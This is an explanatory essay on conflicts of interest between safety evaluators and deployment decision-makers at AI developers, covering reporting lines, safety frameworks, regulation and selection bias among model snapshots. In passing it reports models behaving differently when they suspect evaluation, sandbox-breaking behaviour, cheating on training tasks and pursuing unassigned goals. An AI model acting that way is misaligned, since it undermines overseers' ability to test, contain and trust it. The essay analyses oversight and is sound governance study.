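# Conflicts of interest between deployment decisions and safety evaluations at AI developers

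## Who tests an AI model, who decides to deploy it, and where the interests conflict

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also test those models for danger and decide whether to deploy them. A safety evaluation is a test or analysis of what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators design, run or interpret these tests, and decision-makers can approve, delay or refuse a deployment. A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge fairly also has a stake in the outcome that could bias their judgement. An accountant who owns shares in a company they audit has a conflict of interest even if the company's accounts are correct. An evaluator at an AI company may have a conflict because their employer earns money from the model, or because their manager has promised the model by a certain date.

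Deploying a model means putting it to use, either externally, by giving customers or the public access, or internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, because a company gains a great deal by automating its own researchers' work. METR, an independent evaluation group, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that before a model's public release, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A developer that follows this advice makes at least two deployment decisions for each model, and the decision about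 internal use concerns a tool that its own staff want.

### From training to deployment

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example, although newer models have overtaken it. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public account of the model's abilities and risks, sets out the order of events, which includes four tasks.

Someone has to choose the candidate model. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at successive stages, called snapshots. It also keeps variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and bases its final determination on the release candidates and the trend during training.

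Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model and reported the highest score. It also ran slower exercises, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and biologists used it to plan hypothetical attacks. These exercises took too long to leave until the final version was ready, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It chose that snapshot using the automated scores and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed.

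After the tests, subject experts at Anthropic wrote up their findings and colleagues commented on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's published safety policy on severe risks, made the final decision on how the model changed the company's risk assessment.

The last task is deciding whether to deploy. Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) before giving staff wide access. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic limited external deployment to a small group of partners who would use it for cyber defence.

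The tasks overlap more than this order suggests. Staff had been using an early version for six weeks when the system card appeared on 7 April, and Anthropic found some of the problems in its own safety processes only after using the model internally. By the time a company decides on external deployment, it may already have profited from the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest models, says that before release they helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

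### What a safety evaluation produces

Evaluations produce scores, expert ratings, transcripts and written opinions. They seldom produce a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a single model with two levels of safeguards, gives a fair sample:

- On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
- In a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, the model met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubted the test itself, because the automatic grading could reject workable approaches and pass useless ones.
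- Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0 on a scale that runs to 4.
- In simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive: the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart, and its targets were simulated people.

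Anthropic concluded that the model might cross its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns known weapons, and applied the matching protections as a precaution. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not cross the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The word "inconclusive" is harder to assess from outside. The reasons for it are respectable, but an evaluator who badly wanted the launch could have given exactly the same reasons as one who did not care, and readers cannot tell from the published text which kind of evaluator wrote it.

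Safety evaluations have required more interpretation as models have improved. Anthropic wrote that its overall risk determination for Mythos Preview "involves judgment calls", because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. The remaining evidence was noisy trends and staff impressions, which the company described as inherently subjective. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), suspicion of being under evaluation appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outside readers can interpret the same results very differently. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the system card for those models, discusses Anthropic's findings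 on automated AI research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

Safety evaluation results need interpretation, so a stake in the outcome can matter even when everybody involved is honest and nobody interferes with the test.

### How concentrated the tasks are

In the most concentrated arrangement, the same team trains a model, writes the tests, reads the results and deploys the model to colleagues, without needing to persuade anyone else.

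A company can instead assign testing to separate staff but keep them under the same manager as the builders. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) describes the change as a merger of safety and research teams under a single leader. A month later, in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the leads for specific risks (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement) report to Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese. An evaluator in such a structure who wants to delay a launch must first convince someone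 who is also responsible for research, and that person can settle the disagreement without anyone more senior hearing of it.

When the evaluators and the project team have different managers, a disagreement between them has to go to someone senior to both. The evaluators' pay and promotion no longer depend on the head of the project, but they still depend on the company, and most evaluation takes place inside companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, reports that safety frameworks typically have internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outside assessment as a possible complement. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the 5.1 models in-house. Developers' policies differ on who has the final say, but the evaluators and the decision-makers usually work for the same company.

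### A team against its company, and a company against the public

Two conflicts of interest run through these arrangements, and they call for different remedies.

One sets a team's interest in its own project against the interest of the company. People who have spent a year on a model want to see it launched. Their reputations hang on it, and perhaps their bonuses and next year's budget. The company as a whole may be better off with a delay than with a recall and a lawsuit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits, describes the kind of pressure that results: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) speaks of safety teams pushed to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early so that a deployment can keep to its date. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, make the related charge that companies scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready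 for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Their argument here is one from incentives, not a count of cases, so it establishes a motive and leaves open how often anyone acts on it. (A team may also expect too much of the model it picked without having any stake in it, which is a separate problem.)

The other conflict is between the company's interest and the public's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deployment gains the company 100, and that a disaster would cost society 10,000, of which the company would bear 2,000 through fines, damages and lost business. Deployment is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the chance of disaster multiplied by its cost. If the company's gain is the only benefit counted, deployment is worthwhile for society when the chance is below 1% (100/10,000), but for the company whenever it is below 5% (100/2,000).

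| Chance of disaster | Expected result for society | Expected result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +50 | +90 |
| 3% | −200 | +40 |
| 6% | −500 | −20 |

When the chance of harm is between 1% and 5%, the company gains from a deployment that society should refuse. This can happen even if no one misreads a test. If the evaluators report a 3% chance and the decision-makers believe them, the company still gains by deploying.

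The same arithmetic applies to the team's conflict. Suppose a project leader would gain 10 from a launch and lose 40 in a disaster, mostly in career prospects. The leader benefits on average from launching whenever the chance of disaster is below 25%. Left to decide alone, the leader would launch at a 20% chance, with an expected loss to the company of 300. Giving the decision to someone who weighs the company's whole interest lowers the limit from 25% to 5%. It doesn't lower the limit further to 1%, because everyone in the new arrangement, including the independent-minded evaluator, still works for the company.

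The example leaves out what users gain. If the deployment were also worth 400 to customers and others, society's total gain would be 500 and its limit would rise to 5%, the same as the company's. If others gained still more, the company would be too cautious. In general, a company is too ready to deploy when its share of the possible harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. The two shares may be close for everyday products, but they probably are not for catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the disaster cost 100,000 and the company's part stayed at 2,000, society's limit in the original example would fall to 0.1% while the company's remained at 5%.

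Companies more often decide whether to delay a deployment than whether to cancel it, and their interests can differ from the public's there too. Suppose another month of testing costs the company 10 and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points. That reduction is worth 30 to society and 6 to the company. A company that follows its own interest skips the month, so the conflict with the public affects how much testing takes place as well as what happens afterwards.

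*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out a conflict of interest when companies evaluate how their own models handle sensitive subjects. The work is often sophisticated and open, but the companies are judging themselves, as when a firm audits its own accounts. The paper proposes its own outside method as the remedy, so this criticism partly serves its case, but the conflict exists either way.

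Companies do not always act on the narrow calculation. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and said its safety framework had not required this. Either concern for the public or a wish to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks could explain the choice. When both motives favour withholding a model, as they may have here, the public is safe either way. In the cases between 1% and 5%, however, only the company's restraint protects outsiders, and no internal reporting line can supply that restraint. Outside evaluators might supply it if they do not depend on the developer for other income. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns against letting one organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it.

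### The case for testing close to the builders

OpenAI has made a serious argument for putting evaluators next to the people who build the model. In a statement to Wired quoted by PYMNTS, Chen said that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". In a memo to staff, Chen also wrote that safety work is harder to coordinate because OpenAI now trains models faster and releases them more often.

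One argument for having developers test their own models is that they know them best, and good tests draw on that knowledge. Anthropic's staff could choose a snapshot for the expert exercises on Mythos Preview because they understood how the snapshots differed, and they improved the automated tests by studying where the model failed and rewriting the prompts. An outsider with two weeks to examine a finished model may well underestimate what it can do. Another is that developers can test during training. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* argues that a safety team that arrives at the end of development can identify problems, but only after others have made many of the decisions that shaped the model. Someone who notices during training that a model is learning to cheat on its tasks can change the training, while someone who checks the model at the end can only report the fault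 and ask for a delay.

Critics cited by The Next Web answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Internal testers can also miss problems. Williams and Scurrell point out that these testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like ordinary conversation to a child. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. The developers' familiarity with their models had evidently not been enough to catch these problems.

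The arguments for and against having evaluators work closely with developers partly concern different tasks. Closeness helps mainly with designing and running tests while the model is still being built, and is dangerous mainly when evaluators judge the results and decide on deployment. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes developers' own testing from independent evaluation and calls both necessary, because developers can use their tests to guide their work as they build, while independent evaluators add credibility and can keep their tests secret so that no one tunes a model to pass them. Doing both takes time and money, and a company can reasonably ask how much separation is worth paying for. But if the head of the project also decides a safety researcher's promotion, the researcher is badly placed to say that the launch should wait, even if working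 alongside the builders let the researcher catch a fault months before a later check would have.

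## How AI developers assign testing and deployment decisions today

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company's own staff run most safety evaluations and its executives decide whether to deploy. The three companies differ in how many people must approve a deployment and in what a board or trust can do about it afterwards. Each describes its arrangements in a safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, though some laws now make parts of them mandatory.

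### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of its models, the protections in place and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Subject experts inside the company assess the risks and write the draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The report and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or further development. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision after it is made, when they also receive the report and the internal criticism.

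Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report beforehand only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. For example, if a rival sells a model that helps novices with dangerous chemistry, Anthropic could argue that withholding an equally helpful model would protect nobody. Extra approval makes sense here because every developer can use the argument at once, each pointing to the others, and a company losing customers to a rival has the most reason to find it convincing. The weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose authority the exception limits may also decide whether the analysis played a "major role".

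The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure that safety work has enough resources, and receives complaints from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the "CSO" with the chief executive, the board and the trust as those who could block a big advance in capabilities, which suggests that one person still held both posts in early 2026. A chief science officer can follow the details of a virology test better than most lawyers or auditors could, but also leads the research whose products the test may hold back.

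Anthropic has some checks on its two decision-makers. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all such complaints. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, so some of them could notice if a worrying result disappeared between the draft and the final version. Until July the policy promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

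#### What the board and the trust can do

The trust's main power is to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic describes this power in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, chairs it.

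The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and the safety policy does not let it veto an ordinary deployment. Trustees who objected to a deployment could replace directors until the board agreed with them, but that is a drastic response to a disagreement about a single model, and customers might already be using the model by the time the new directors met. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust more practical powers. The trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and the company must brief it regularly.

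Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share structure as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust is independent only as long as the people it oversees allow it to be. The board also has a safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no task of its own.

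#### Decisions between reports

Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. For internal deployment, the analysis can come later, within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also review the internal deployments made since the previous report, explain how it reached those decisions and assess whether they still appear reasonable. Because this review takes place after deployment, it can improve only later decisions.

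Anthropic has some process before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* for August 2026 devotes a section to it. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

#### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Several obligations in the policy begin only when Anthropic concludes that its technology has reached a certain level. The threshold for automated research and development is the most important at present. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. For the second condition, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

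In August Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR read the unredacted report and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate is so close to the threshold that honest experts could reach either conclusion, and a company could reach the one it prefers.

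In November Anthropic changed its position. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic stated that the company had met the threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's trajectory. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the forecasts behind the determination are not public.

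The difference between the two statements matters because the policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that the review is not yet required. Anthropic's interpretation of its own evidence therefore helps determine when outsiders must review it.

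Anthropic's executives have more room for judgement than they had a year ago. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and concludes that it rests on trust. Anthropic may well be right about competition, but the new version also removes a rule that an evaluator could have cited to an executive who wanted to launch.

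### OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework separates advice from decision more explicitly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Staff test the model and describe its abilities in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches the level OpenAI calls "High" in any of these areas, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of safety leaders from across the company. The group weighs the evidence, can ask for more, and recommends what protections the model needs before deployment.

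The group can advise against a launch but cannot stop one. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendations, makes the final decision on deployment and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Anthropic's procedure, by contrast, requires the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, so on paper that officer can say no to the chief executive. How often OpenAI's leadership has rejected the group's advice would be a better measure of the group's influence than the framework's wording, but OpenAI doesn't routinely publish that information.

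The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above OpenAI's leadership, can review decisions and demand information from executives, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee kept its authority when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It is a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, so he has no duty to the company's investors.

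This committee has more direct power over a particular release than Anthropic's trust does, but using that power depends on good information. Part-time directors do not run evaluations, and they learn about a model mostly from the executives whose decision they might reverse. If several managers soften a report before it reaches the committee, the directors may see no reason for a delay.

The July 2026 merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese therefore matters, even though it did not change who makes the final decision. Mark Chen's reasons for the merger were that it would let safety work influence development earlier and make coordination easier. Those reasons concern the quality of safety work during development, not how an evaluator's objection would reach the Safety Advisory Group if Glaese disagreed with it.

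The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which evaluated severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the leads for specific risks were still in place. The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, since specialists can carry on with the same tests after a reorganisation. But even by OpenAI's account, the people who assess severe risks now work under an executive who is also responsible for research.

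### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" as points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When evaluators find early warning signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, the company prepares a response. Before the company releases a model that has reached one, it writes a structured argument, called a safety case, that the protections make the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must find the argument adequate. The third version extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

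Committees make these decisions, so no single named executive is responsible for them. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In 2025 the company said that its chief operating officer and a senior responsibility executive jointly led the first council, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the second. A council may be harder for one impatient manager to sway, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know who approved a launch or whether anyone voted against it.

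Google separates some safety testing from model development. Its technical reports on the Gemini models describe two kinds of internal safety test. The team developing a model runs its own tests throughout training to find and correct faults. A group outside that team runs "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. This group shares its broad findings with the developers but withholds the test questions so that nobody can train the model to pass them. The developers therefore don't control all the evidence about their model, although both groups work for Google.

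### The three chains side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Internal experts, with some outside testers | Internal teams under the vice-president of research and safety, with some outside testers | The model's developers during training; a separate internal group before release; some outside testers |
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group | The staff who prepare the safety case |
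| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An internal governance body, such as a safety council |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its general authority over executives; the trust, by replacing directors | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The framework names nobody |
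| Who learns afterwards | The board and the trust; at least 200 staff; the public, with redactions | The Safety and Security Committee; the public, through system cards | The public, through model cards; in some serious cases, governments |

At all three companies, the decision-maker is usually someone responsible for the company's commercial success. The main difference is in the fourth row of the table. OpenAI has the clearest route for reversing a decision about a particular model, Anthropic's trust has a strong but slow power over the board, and Google DeepMind's framework leaves reversals to the ordinary management of a very large company.

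Other developers have similar arrangements. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team reads the risk assessment and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Microsoft's framework of the same month leaves the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, subject to board oversight and to internal audit, a unit that checks other units and reports to the board. Amazon's evaluators send any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership decides whether to deploy. In its framework of August 2025, xAI planned to assign "risk owners", staff responsible for reducing particular dangers.

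### Choosing to wait

These arrangements do not always lead to the fastest possible launch. OpenAI slowed one of its models in August 2026. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

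Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing release addresses the danger to and from outside users, while pausing pretraining delays the creation of a more capable model and therefore when staff could start using it.

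By Amodei's account, a six-week delay is a real setback, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. Version 3.4 commits the company to delaying development in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but Amodei's description of a close race does not fit that case. The policy also lets the company pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, and it seems to have done so here. A month earlier, Mowshowitz, a close reader of the company's documents, had read the share filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, so the delay went further than he had expected.

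It is harder to tell how much credit the decision chain deserves. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic chose this standard and will judge whether it has met it. The announcement came eleven days after the company completed the largest share offering on record, which raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other factors may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. Such restraint shows that executives with a strong interest in deployment can still choose to wait. A harder test would be a delay that the evaluators wanted and the chief executive did not, but there is no public record of such a disagreement in either company's case.

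### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on how a company should assign responsibilities internally. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

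The safety and security chapter asks signatories to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts, in a way that suits the company's size and structure:

- Oversight belongs to the board or one of its committees.
- Ownership belongs to the executives and managers whose work creates the risk.
- Support and monitoring belong to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
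- Assurance, which means checking that the whole system works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board.

Under the code's rule on monitoring, the monitoring role could not go to a chief science officer who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, as at Anthropic, or to a vice-president for both research and safety, as at OpenAI. The companies can comply by giving the role to somebody else, but then the executive with the independence the code asks for would not be the one who approves deployments or manages the evaluators.

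Under the code, companies should also give staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives to make an unbiased assessment likely. They must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. None of these people has a veto, so an executive who has heard from the monitors, auditors and outside evaluators can still decide to deploy, but must then justify the decision to the Commission's AI Office.

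California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, how they use third parties to assess risks, and how their internal governance ensures that these processes are followed. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. The law protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

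The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but lets the developer choose who makes which decisions. A company that put one person in charge of research, evaluation and deployment could comply by describing that arrangement accurately and sticking to it. The company must say how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to use any or to get outside approval before a deployment.

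This makes the choice of document important. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the procedure involving the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust is largely voluntary, and the document that California can most easily enforce barely covers the first deployment of a dangerous model, which is normally internal.

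New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Its staff could ask harder questions about a company's decisions than the public can, but the act leaves those decisions to the company.

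Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous deployment. In his November essay, Amodei asks for stronger outside control than the state laws contain: mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators working inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and a block on training or deploying models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Such a block would give someone outside the company a veto. For now, the developer decides whether to deploy under the European code and both state laws.

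## Why the option a team picks tends to disappoint

By the time an executive considers a deployment, someone has usually picked the model from several candidates, often because it did best on the tests. The picked model tends to do worse than its results suggested, even if nobody had a stake in the choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, in which the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

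Smith and Winkler work on decision analysis, the practice of ranking options by their estimated value. They cite earlier research on similar disappointments, including a 1971 article on competitive bidding, a 1974 note on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and Harrison and March's *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). A postdecision surprise is the gap between what people expected of the option they chose and what they got. According to the optimizer's curse, these surprises will be unpleasant on average, however careful the estimates were.

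### Ten candidates and a bar of 93

Suppose a company has ten candidate versions of a model and scores each out of 100 on how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. Each score equals the candidate's true quality plus an error, which comes from things like which questions were in the test and how the model's answers varied between runs. The error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and the candidates' errors are independent of each other.

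The candidates average 90 points. Their true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them are within 2 points of the average. The measurement error is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2. The company requires at least 93 points to deploy, and it picks the candidate with the highest score.

The winner's expected score depends on the spread of the scores. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score on average 1.54 × 2.83 ≈ 4.4 points above the mean of 90, or about 94.4.

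Some of that lead is luck. When quality and error are normally distributed, the expected lead divides between them in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so about 2.2 points of the lead are real and 2.2 are error. The winner's true level averages about 92.2, which is below the bar of 93 even though its measured score is above it.

In general:

expected shortfall = (error variance ÷ total variance) × standard deviation of the scores × expected highest of *n* standard normal draws

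The last term grows with the number of candidates, but ever more slowly. With the same averages and spreads as before, the results are:

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true level | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 2.9 |

The bar of 93 becomes more misleading than the averages suggest. If many companies ran this ten-candidate contest, the winner would score at least 93 at about 79% of them, but its true level would be that high at only about 31%.

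Nobody in the example favours any candidate. Each score is an unbiased estimate, and the errors of all ten average out to zero. The winner's score is still too high on average, because an error that raises a candidate's score also helps it win. If the team had tested only one candidate, it would have had nothing to select from, and a score of 90 would on average be correct.

Picking the top scorer is still the right choice. Its true level is 2.2 points better than that of a candidate picked at random, and with equally reliable scores no other choice does better on average. The mistake is to treat its score of 94.4 as its true level. More accurate testing would improve both the choice and the estimate. If the error's standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, the winner's true level would rise to about 92.8 and the shortfall would drop to about 0.7. Halving the error takes about four times as many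 questions when the error comes from random sampling of questions.

### When the candidates are nearly alike

The paper gives an example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each is measured with an error whose standard deviation is one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a team that picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with thirty options, the average highest estimate is about 2.

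Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than *The Optimizer's Curse* originally claimed. After a reader found errors in the paper's figures for this case, Smith and Winkler (2007) published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time in this case but should still expect some disappointment. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and the chance of picking the best option rises to 92%.

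This matters for AI developers because their final candidates are often very similar, such as snapshots from a single training run or versions that differ only in the last stage of training. If the true differences are small, error accounts for most of the differences in score. The curse is therefore much weaker for a developer comparing a new model with one from two years ago than for one choosing among ten snapshots from the same month.

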